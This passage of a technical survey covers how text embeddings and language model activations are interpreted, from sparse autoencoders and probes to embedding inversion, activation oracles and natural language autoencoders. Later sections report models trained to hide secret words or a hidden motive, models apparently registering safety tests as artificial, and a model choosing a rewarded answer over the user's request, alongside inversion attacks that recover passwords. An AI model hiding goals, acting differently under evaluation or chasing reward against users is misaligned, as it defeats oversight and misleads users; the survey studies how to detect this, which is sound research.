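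The results on colour suggest that the map passes on information from the other encoder, since a map that only imitated CLIP shouldn't recognize colours better than CLIP does. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the map fails on digits because the encoders don't represent the differences between them, but it may instead have never learned to translate that part of the space, since ImageNet contains few pictures of digits. A probe trained on the encoders' embeddings of labelled digits would tell these possibilities apart.

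The names and boundaries of the concepts come from CLIP, and the evidence for them comes from the other encoder. The map discards anything the other encoder represents that doesn't help predict CLIP's embeddings, so no list of words can recover it. A text encoder doesn't need such a map, because it can embed the names of concepts itself. Mapping its embeddings into CLIP's space would describe a text in terms of what photo captions usually mention, and would probably lose properties that matter little for matching text to pictures, such as verb tense.

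## Learning the list of concepts from the embeddings themselves

CES and SpLiCE can't name a concept missing from their prepared lists. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, raise a similar objection to probes and concept directions, which test for known concepts and can miss new ones the network has learned. A sparse autoencoder learns its list of concepts from a large set of vectors without labels, and the concepts are named afterwards.

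### From a vector to features and back

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each vector from a few features out of a large learned set. For an embedding x, it computes

h = TopK(Wₑx + bₑ) (the encoder)

x̂ = W_d h + b_d (the decoder)

The encoder gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest, and any negative scores, to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a column of W_d, and adds up the results. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimize the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over all the texts.

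Suppose there are four features, the constants are zero, and the encoder scores each feature by its dot product with the embedding. With k = 2, the match report at (2, 1, 2) gives:

| Feature | Direction | Score | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | −1.0 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2.8×(0.8, 0, 0.6) + 1×(0, 1, 0) = (2.24, 1, 1.68). The squared error is 0.16, less than 2 percent of the embedding's squared length of 9. Feature 1 happens to be the sports direction from earlier, but the autoencoder does not label it.

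The limit on active features could make them meaningful. Without it, any three directions at right angles would rebuild every vector perfectly, so training would not favor one set over another. Under the limit, a set of directions gives a low error only if a few of them are enough to rebuild each text's vector. SpLiCE also rebuilds a vector from a few positively weighted directions, but its directions are the embeddings of words chosen in advance.

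Some autoencoders replace TopK with a penalty of λ times the sum of the scores. The penalty also lowers scores that should stay high. In the example, λ = 0.8 is just enough to bring feature 3 to zero, but it also cuts feature 1 from 2.8 to 2.4.

Sparse descriptions of sentences predate current encoders. In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) rewrote each 500-number embedding using a few of 2,000 learned directions. They scored each coordinate by how similar its ten highest-ranked sentences were to one another. On photo captions, the average score rose only from −3 to −2.86, compared with −3.12 for random pairs of sentences. When they instead limited the number of active coordinates during encoder training, some coordinates had a clear theme, such as things "laying" on other things, while others had no obvious one.

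### How features get names

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, were among the first to apply the method to modern text embeddings. They embedded the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and trained separate autoencoders for the two fields. The smallest had 3,072 features with 16 active at a time, and the largest had 9,216 with 64 active. To name a feature, they

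1. took the five abstracts with the highest scores for it, and some random abstracts on which it was inactive,
2. asked GPT-4o what the first group had in common that the second lacked,
3. gave this label to a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, which rated from −1 to 1 how confident it was that the feature would be active on each of six other abstracts, and
4. calculated the correlation between these ratings and the feature's actual activity.

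The median correlation was 0.85 to 0.98 in astrophysics and 0.65 to 0.71 in machine learning. Smaller autoencoders scored higher, probably because broad features are easier to name. The test is rough, though, because it used only six abstracts per feature, three that activated the feature and three that didn't. A model that guessed yes or no at random would get all six right for 1 feature in 64, or about 140 of the largest autoencoder's features.

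*Discover-then-Name* (2024) instead names features by matching them to CLIP's embeddings of a large vocabulary. The features are still learned, but their names are again limited to a fixed list.

Feldhus and Kopf report that language models often give labels that are too broad or generic. Suppose a feature is active only on texts about football, and a model labels it "sports" based on its top five texts. If the inactive texts in the test are recipes and tax forms, the label gets a perfect score. Only a text about another sport, such as a tennis report, would expose the mistake. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* by having language models turn some of their labels into exact search patterns. About half the labels matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

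Labels also change with the prompt and the model that writes them. A feature may represent different things at different strengths, which a label based on the texts that activate it most strongly would miss. A label's high score may partly reflect how good the scoring model is at spotting patterns. Most scores measure only which texts activate a feature, so they can't show whether changing the feature has the effect its label suggests.

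Before sparse autoencoders became common, researchers labelled single coordinates inside networks in much the same way. The best-known attempt produced 307,200 labels for the language model GPT-2 XL. Feldhus and Kopf note that only about 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Feature splitting and feature families

A larger autoencoder may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. Suppose football reports have the embedding (1, 0.5) and tennis reports (1, −0.5), and the autoencoder can use one feature per text and no constants. With only one feature in total, the best direction is (1, 0), which represents both sports with a squared error of 0.25 per text. With two features, the autoencoder can point one at each sport and reduce the error to zero, leaving no feature for sports in general. The lack of a "sports" feature is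 therefore no evidence that the embeddings lack the concept.

For each feature of a larger autoencoder, O'Neill and colleagues found the feature of a smaller one with the most similar direction. Some features had nearly the same label as their match, and others covered a narrower part of the same subject. A few had little in common with their closest match, so the smaller autoencoder had probably missed part of the embedding space.

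They also looked for feature families within one autoencoder, made up of a broad parent and narrower children. For each pair of features they calculated

share = (abstracts on which both i and j are active) / (abstracts on which i is active)

and dropped shares below 0.1. They then joined the features into a tree using the strongest links, with the more common feature of each pair as the parent. A typical family had five to seven features, and 23 to 41 percent of features belonged to a family with a reliable label.

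In the smallest astrophysics autoencoder, children were active with their parent about 11 times as often as with one another. In machine learning the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, so the hierarchy is much weaker. A very common feature can look like a parent by accident, since a feature active on half of all abstracts would pass the 0.1 threshold with almost any other feature.

A user can edit a search by changing a feature's score, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the rebuilt embedding. Removing feature 1 from the match report, for example, subtracts 2.8×(0.8, 0, 0.6). O'Neill and colleagues took 50 queries in each field, removed one active feature from each and strengthened an unrelated one. A language model then compared the top ten papers before and after the edit and chose, from five options, which feature had changed. When the edited query had a cosine of 0.75 with the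 original, the model's choices were about 20 percent more accurate than when another language model had rewritten the query in words. Editing whole families worked better than rewriting only when the aim was to remove a subject.

The edits therefore tend to have the effects their labels describe, at least for the features with the best labels, which were the only ones tested. It is still unknown whether the edits help people find better papers.

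### Searching with features alone

Park, Kim and Ko (2025, *Decoding Dense Embeddings*) tested how much of an encoder's search ability the features preserve. They trained autoencoders on embeddings from SimLM, an encoder built for search, using 8.8 million web passages and half a million queries from the MS MARCO collection. Each autoencoder had 32 times as many features as the embedding has coordinates.

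They also searched without any embeddings, using the formula of the word-matching method BM25 with features in place of words. A passage's score is a sum over the features it shares with the query. Each term grows with the feature's strength in both texts, up to a limit, and with its rarity:

rarity of feature i = log [ passages in total / (1 + passages on which i is active) ]

In the table, the search score for a query is 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, or 0 if it isn't in the top ten. The error is relative to the error from always guessing the average embedding.

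| Method | Error | Average search score |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | – | 0.411 |
| Rebuilt, 32 active features | 0.190 | 0.328 |
| Rebuilt, 128 active features | 0.107 | 0.371 |
| Features alone, at most 24 per passage | – | 0.343 |
| Features alone, at most 65 per passage | – | 0.368 |
| SPLADE, a neural word-matching method | – | 0.340 |
| BM25 | – | 0.183 |

The 24 features per passage came from the autoencoder with 32 active features, yet they ranked passages better than the embeddings rebuilt from all 32. This is probably because the formula gives less weight to common features, which tend to be vague. Learning the features seems to be an advantage in search, since the question-based embeddings described earlier did worse than BM25. On a smaller test with many queries about specific names, however, the features scored lower than SPLADE (0.634 versus 0.671).

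The features help when a query and its answer use different words. One query used the word "womb", while the right passage used "uterus". Both activated a feature labelled "Uterine anatomy and health significance", along with vaguer ones such as "Concept of elevation and progress". On 988 queries for which BM25 missed the right passage completely, the features scored 0.143, compared with 0.106 for SPLADE and 0.185 for the original embeddings.

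People could also identify a passage from the labels of its active features, picking it out of ten passages 94 percent of the time. The other nine were random, so knowing the general subject was often enough. In a harder test, people had to choose which of two passages SimLM had ranked higher for a query, and they were right 90 to 94 percent of the time.

Increasing the number of active features improved the reconstruction but made each feature less clear. Park and colleagues showed a language model nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't. The model identified the odd one out 86 percent of the time with 32 active features and 76 percent with 128.

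### Whether features make better probes

If features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few of them might need fewer examples than a probe on the raw vector. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the yes and no examples and fitted a regularized logistic regression to them. They compared this with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations.

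Someone who tries many probes and reports the best test score will find an apparent winner by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score for each task and only then measured its AUC on test data. They did this with and without feature probes among the options. With plenty of data, they chose a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including feature probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

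They then made the tasks harder by training on as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabeling up to half of the training texts. The feature probes didn't improve results on average in any of these conditions. They often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts. For example, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because the French phrase doesn't activate it.

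Some automatic labels were wrong too. One feature detected Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Earlier work found a small advantage for feature probes, but this may have come from a weak baseline. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, feature probes won on 2.2 percent of datasets. When feature probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6 percent. This fell to 8.7 percent when ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

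Kantamneni and colleagues don't draw a general conclusion about sparse autoencoders from this result. Even a perfect list of features might help little, because an ordinary probe can already find any useful direction. They also tested language model activations, not text embeddings, though I see no obvious reason for the result to reverse for embeddings.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that probing is the wrong test for sparse autoencoders. Features keep only part of the information in a vector, so a probe for a known concept is at a disadvantage when it uses them instead of the full vector. But unlike a probe, features can suggest which concepts to look for.

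Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used features for this purpose. Given many headlines and the number of clicks each received, their method works as follows:

1. Embed the headlines and train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings.
2. Select the features that best predict clicks, for example with a linear regression whose penalty sets most weights to zero.
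3. Have a language model name each selected feature by comparing headlines that activate it with headlines that don't.

Each name is then a hypothesis, such as that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more engagement, or that restaurant reviews mentioning food safety give lower ratings. On real datasets, Movva and colleagues' method found about twice as many statistically significant relationships as other methods, with 10 to 100 times less computing than recent methods based on language models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses features to compare chatbots and finds, for instance, that Grok-4 asks users for additional context much more often than GPT-5 does.

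Peng and colleagues argue that an unreliable feature does less harm here than in a probe. Once a concept has a name, a person or a language model can label the texts for it directly, and the feature is no longer needed. A wrong name, like the one for Italy, would probably produce a hypothesis that these labels don't support.

This protects well against false findings caused by bad labels, but it can't reveal a concept that the autoencoder missed. A confirmed hypothesis may also reflect a third factor, such as the type of restaurant. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this second problem by accounting for known factors when selecting features.

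The two sets of results are compatible. A probe on the raw vectors is the better choice for detecting a known concept, but there is more reason to train an autoencoder when you don't know which concepts to look for. Peng and colleagues concede that people who care mainly about known concepts may see little reason for more work on sparse autoencoders.

### Checking a detector of AI-written text

Dugan and colleagues use features for a known task, but mainly to see what a classifier relies on. Schools and journals use detectors of AI-written text to make decisions about people, who usually can't find out why a detector flagged their work.

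The researchers trained the language model Gemma-2-2b as a detector and applied sparse autoencoders to its activations at four layers. For each feature, they kept the highest value in the document. A language model named each feature from texts with a range of scores, including texts where the feature was inactive, and then used the name to predict how strongly 50 texts would activate the feature. The final logistic regression used only features whose predicted scores had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the true scores. A second version used activations from Gemma-2-2b before it was trained as a detector.

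The table gives F1 scores, which are high if a classifier catches most AI texts and rarely flags human ones. The last two columns are for texts from different sources than the training data.

| Classifier | Familiar texts | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures of writing style | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Trained detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Named features of the detector | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
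| Named features of the original model | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

The named features keep most of the detector's accuracy but, like the detector, perform poorly on the COLING test set. The original model's features do far better on that set. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kantamneni and colleagues' results, because Dugan and colleagues didn't compare the original model's features with an ordinary linear probe on the same activations. The improvement may come from leaving the language model unchanged rather than from using the features.

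The names were most useful on academic peer reviews. Every classifier the researchers trained on them was nearly perfect, which suggested that the task contained shortcuts. One of the strongest signs of GPT-4o was a double colon after a bold heading, which appeared in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 of GPT-4o's. Signs of human authors included sentences that begin with "I" and opinions softened with "seems". Dugan and colleagues point out that a formatting habit could be legitimate evidence if a model shows it everywhere. The classifier can't distinguish such evidence from a shortcut, but with the names a person can examine each feature and decide whether to exclude it.

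### Comparing unstable features with human concepts

Training a second autoencoder on the same vectors can produce a different list. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025), small changes in the starting weights, the number of features or the number active at once can lead to very different features with a similar reconstruction error. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. We therefore can't use reconstruction error to tell which list is meaningful. We can't use naming scores either, because even autoencoders with random weights can score well. A sensible precaution is to train several autoencoders and put more trust in features that recur.

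Rocchi and colleagues propose comparing the features with concepts that people have chosen. Their reference is a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then uses only those predictions to choose a category. It learns a direction for each concept. Both methods combine directions using weights that are never negative, and the set of vectors that such combinations can produce is a concept cone:

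cone = { α₁d₁ + … + αₙdₙ, with every αⱼ ≥ 0 }

For example, the cone of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) contains (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.35 times the first plus 0.75 times the second. It doesn't contain (0, 1), because that would need a weight of −0.75 on the first. If the learned features are meaningful, a few of them should combine to give each human concept's direction. To test this, the researchers use SpLiCE's calculation, with learned features in place of words and a concept direction in place of an image. Coverage is the squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by that of the originals. R² measures how well a linear map predicts the human concepts' scores from the features' scores.

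The experiments used image encoders. On ImageNet images with ResNet-50, a trained autoencoder had a coverage of 0.17 and an R² of 0.71, while a random one had a coverage of 0.87 and an R² of 0.32. Random directions score well on coverage because they point in all directions. The experiments used twice as many directions as dimensions, and at that ratio the cone of random directions has a 50% chance of being the whole space, which contains every possible concept.

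Containment, the account's central idea, is therefore weak evidence by itself, and Rocchi and colleagues recommend combining several measures. Allowing more active features raised coverage and R² but made individual features less similar to individual human concepts. Using about twice as many features as dimensions gave the best balance. Park and colleagues used 32 times as many for text, but the image results may not apply to text.

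The comparison can show that an autoencoder has recovered familiar concepts. It is less useful for unfamiliar concepts, which are the main reason for using an autoencoder, because a feature that matches no human concept could be either a new concept or an accident of training.

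## Turning an embedding back into sentences

Probes, word lists and sparse autoencoders describe a vector with labels, while a language model can write whole sentences about it. Researchers use language models this way for two purposes. The first is embedding inversion, where the goal is to recover the original text word for word, so anyone who has that text can check the result. The second is to describe what the vector encodes in ordinary sentences. A language model trained to do this is called a verbalizer, and its descriptions are often much harder to check.

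### Guess, re-embed and correct

Inversion is a search problem. Given an embedding e from an encoder φ, the aim is to find the text whose own embedding is most similar to e:

x̂ = arg maxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Nobody can try every text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible texts of 32 tokens. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced a method called vec2text that searches by trial and correction:

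1. Train a language model on many texts and their embeddings, so that it can write a first guess from an embedding alone.
2. Embed the guess with the same encoder.
3. Give a second model, the corrector, the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the guess itself. The corrector writes a revised text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times.

In each round, a more thorough version keeps the several candidate texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. The method has to embed new texts but doesn't need the encoder's weights, so it also works with commercial services.

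With the encoder GTR-base and 32-token Wikipedia passages, none of the first guesses was exactly right, although their embeddings had an average cosine of 0.91 with the target. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 41 percent of the passages exactly, and the thorough version recovered 92 percent. With an OpenAI encoder of the time, the thorough version recovered 61 percent of 32-token passages but only 8 percent of passages that averaged 81 tokens. The guesses for the longer passages still had an average cosine of 0.99 with the target, so two texts can have almost the same embedding and differ in wording.

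In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) repeated these tests with the models that Morris and colleagues had trained. They reproduced the main results, recovering 94 percent of the GTR-base passages and 8.1 percent of the longer OpenAI ones. They also found that an inverter works badly on texts of a length it wasn't trained for. The inverter for 32-token OpenAI passages was not publicly available, so they used the one for longer passages, which recovered only 4.8 percent of the 32-token ones. That inverter also recovered 36 percent of easy passwords, such as "sandy13", and 4 percent of hard ones.

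In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied vec2text to two commercial encoders newer than the 2023 ones, with GTR-base for comparison. They used 800 texts of each type, all 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed only five rounds of correction with a single candidate. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
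|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The health-related texts were short prompts that contained words such as "symptom" or "doctor", not patient records.

### What inversion shows about an embedding

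A high recovery rate shows that an embedding contains enough information to pick out one text from an enormous number of possible ones. This fits Pimentel and colleagues' argument that an encoder's vectors can contain as much information as the text itself. A low rate is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because the inverter may be weak. The recovery rate for GTR-base was 92 percent in the 2023 results and between 6 and 15 percent in the 2026 results, although the later texts were no longer than the earlier ones. The two studies trained the inverter differently and let it search for different lengths of time.

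The inverter's output also depends on its own knowledge of language. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they didn't test the inverter without an embedding, or with the embedding of a different text, so they can't separate what it gets from the embedding from what it already knows. An inverter with no information about the text would rarely produce the right 70-character sentence, so the embedding must supply a lot of the information. But knowledge of common phrases could explain much of the gap between health instructions and code, since many health instructions may begin with a phrase like "What are the symptoms of".

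Inversion explains little about how an embedding organizes its information. Suppose someone passed every embedding through a non-linear function that a neural network can undo. A concept that had its own direction might lose it, and similarities between texts could change completely, but an inverter trained on the altered vectors could still recover the same texts.

The recovered text also doesn't show how strongly each part of it affects the embedding. If an inverter recovers "the drug is not safe", the word "not" must have left some trace in the vector, but that trace may be so small that a search engine treats the sentence like its opposite. Seputis and Langerak found evidence that recovering exact wording depends on such small differences. On a collection of arguments, rounding each coordinate to 8 bits left the search score at 0.281, but the word overlap between recovered and original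 texts fell from 59 to 19 out of 100. The inverter was trained on unrounded vectors, so one trained on rounded vectors might recover more.

### Putting a foreign vector into a prompt

Some vectors have no original text, such as the midpoint between the embeddings of two films. In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models*, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) built the Embedding Language Model (ELM) to describe such vectors.

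ELM adds an adapter to a language model. The adapter is a small two-layer network that turns an embedding from a different space into a vector like those the language model uses for tokens. When the embedding represents a film, this vector replaces the film's title in a prompt, such as a request for a plot summary, and ELM gets no other information about the film.

To create training data for 24 such tasks, the researchers gave film titles to a larger language model, PaLM 2-L, and had it write the answers. ELM then learned to produce the same answers from the films' embeddings, which an encoder had computed from plot descriptions and reviews. The researchers trained only the adapter at first, then the whole model. Training didn't converge when they skipped the first stage.

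For test films, 100 people rated how well each output agreed with the plot, on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries scored 0.87, but descriptions of what two films had in common scored only 0.37. Tennenholtz and colleagues also embedded ELM's output with the original encoder and compared the result with the vector that ELM started from, a check that works even for films that don't exist. For summaries, the average cosine was 0.91. Vec2text's first guesses had the same average with GTR-base, and none of them was exactly right. The encoders differ, so the comparison is rough, but a summary with a cosine of 0.91 could probably still contain many mistakes.

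If ELM can recognize a well-known film from its embedding, it can describe the plot from what it learned about the film in training. A correct detail in the summary may therefore not be in the embedding.

### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about the activations of other language models. An activation oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At an early layer, the software adds each activation vᵢ to the oracle's own activation hᵢ at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

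hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖

Steering adds a vector in the same way to change what a model writes, but here the aim is to describe the added vector.

Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will describe. It then trains on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions a chatbot has received, such as what tone it should use
- yes-or-no questions based on seven classification datasets
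- predicting up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the text that produced the activations.

The prediction task needs no labels, so its examples can come from any collection of text. Adding this task to the other two usually improved results, even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

An oracle could in theory succeed just by recovering the input text and answering from it, so the most informative tests involve facts that aren't in the text. In one, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had trained to play a version of Taboo, in which each model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method based on internal activations. The oracle did better than earlier activation-based methods in all three tests, each with a different kind of secret,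 but in one of them clever prompting of the model itself worked better than the oracle.

Another test used models that had been taught the favourite foods, sports and other details of 100 fictional people. The oracle received activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Its accuracy was about 14 percent for three open-weight models, compared with about 5 percent for a copy without oracle training, and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle can therefore extract some information that isn't in the input text. But the open-weight models could answer more than 80 percent of such questions when asked directly, so the oracle missed most of what they had learned. Some of this knowledge may not have been in the activations for the name.

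### Rebuilding the vector from its description

Oracles learn mostly from questions whose answers researchers already know. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need these answers, because its training checks a description by rebuilding the vector from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the version that Anthropic released in May 2026. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces a vector ĥ. Training minimizes

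loss = E‖h − ĥ‖²

where E is the average over activations and over the explanations that the verbalizer might write. A sparse autoencoder minimizes the same kind of error, but passes the vector through a few numerical features instead of a paragraph. The researchers report the result as

variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. This is R² for whole vectors.

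The verbalizer and the reconstructor can't start as plain copies of the language model, because the verbalizer would write nonsense, having never received an activation as a token. The researchers therefore began with supervised training, for which they cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. After this stage, the variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

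Reinforcement learning then raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8. The explanation consists of sampled words, so the reconstruction error can't be traced back through it to the verbalizer's weights in the usual way. The verbalizer generates several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor learns at the same time by ordinary regression. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer's writing can drift. For the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs and raised the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71.

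The explanations also became more informative during training. On five tests with known answers, such as classifying a text from the explanation alone, scores rose for all three Claude models tested, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, classification accuracy rose from 83 to 86 percent.

### Editing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a rhyme to test whether an explanation relates to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break, before the second line began, mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggests that the model had planned the rhyme.

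They then edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the difference between them,

Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

served as a steering vector at the line break. With enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the poem, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on this model.

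The test shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in words into a vector that has roughly the intended effect. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was true, because adding a vector for "mouse" might make a mouse appear in the output even if the activation had contained no plan.

Another test avoids part of this problem. A system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the vectors for the two versions. This produced odd answers much more often than steering with a random vector. The edit didn't name the new answer, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word. But the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's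 public service.

### Invented details that fit the theme

The explanations often contain false statements about the text, called confabulations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the explanation in the rhyme example quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Confabulations usually fit the text's topic. For example, the explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

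Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract claims from explanations and check them against the original texts. Claims about the general theme were true most often, followed by claims about names and then supposed quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

They also ran the verbalizer on each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often a claim about the final token had appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. They therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several tokens. This is sensible, but the repetitions aren't independent evidence. Activations at neighbouring tokens are similar, so a mistake the verbalizer tends to make could also recur.

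A text embedding is a single vector, so there are no neighbours to compare it with. The closest substitute is to sample several descriptions of the same embedding and look for claims they share. This can filter out random inventions but not systematic ones.

Claims about the model's processing also can't be checked against the text. In safety tests, some explanations described the situation as artificial even though the model had written nothing of the kind. Such descriptions were more common in 10 of 16 evaluations than in a comparison set of real coding sessions. They became more common when researchers steered the model towards treating the situation as a test, and less common when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic never made them more common. This indirect evidence suggests that the general theme of the explanations reflects something real in the activations,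 but it doesn't confirm any particular sentence.

### Concepts an oracle learns not to report

Besides giving false descriptions, a verbalizer can leave out a concept that is easy to find in the vector. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations.

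The opposite happened. The table shows how often an oracle named the secret word for models that gave helpful hints and had been trained only on Taboo conversations.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Word named (%) |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret word | 94 |
| A model with a different secret word | 71 |
| A model with the same secret word | 35 |

When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The problem therefore affects whichever word was present during the oracle's own training.

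A linear probe could still identify the word from the oracle's internal activations far more often than chance, so the information reached the oracle even though it was missing from the answer. Undoing the training changes in a group of middle layers restored much of the word's probability. All the oracles were trained on the same questions, and the secret word was in the background of every activation but didn't help answer them, so the oracle probably learned to ignore it. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret. The study covers only one base model and five words.

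A natural language autoencoder could have a similar blind spot. If every activation contains the same component, the reconstructor can add it each time even if the explanation never mentions it. But the available evidence is encouraging. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, and the explanations mentioned that motive more as training progressed. According to Anthropic, an automated auditor with access to these explanations identified the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent with other tools. When the researchers used a later layer, however, the explanations mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

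### Whether an oracle's confidence means anything

An oracle that is often wrong would still be useful if its confidence showed which answers to trust. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracle often answers even when it has little information to base an answer on. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of measuring confidence on four oracles, using the Taboo task with 20 possible words and 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and method.

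For example, a confidence score is well calibrated if answers with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one. The table gives the range across the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence score | AUC | Calibration error |
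|---|---|---|
| A number that the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Probability of the answer's own words | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability when choosing from the 20 words | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

The oracles' stated confidence scores were useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. Agreement among sampled answers is a much better measure of confidence and needs no labelled examples, but it requires 20 answers instead of one.

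Having the oracle choose from a list of candidates gave the best separation between right and wrong answers on every oracle, and raised accuracy from 22–43 percent to 53–65 percent. When an oracle answered freely and got the word wrong, it usually wrote something generic such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of these cases, it chose the right word when given the list, so it had information that its free answer didn't reveal, as with the blind spots.

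A list of candidates removes the main advantage of a verbalizer, which is that nobody has to name the concepts beforehand. With a list, the oracle does much the same job as a probe. Torrielli and colleagues also tested only one-word answers, whereas a paragraph with ten claims would need a confidence score for each.

### Whether a good reconstruction makes a description true

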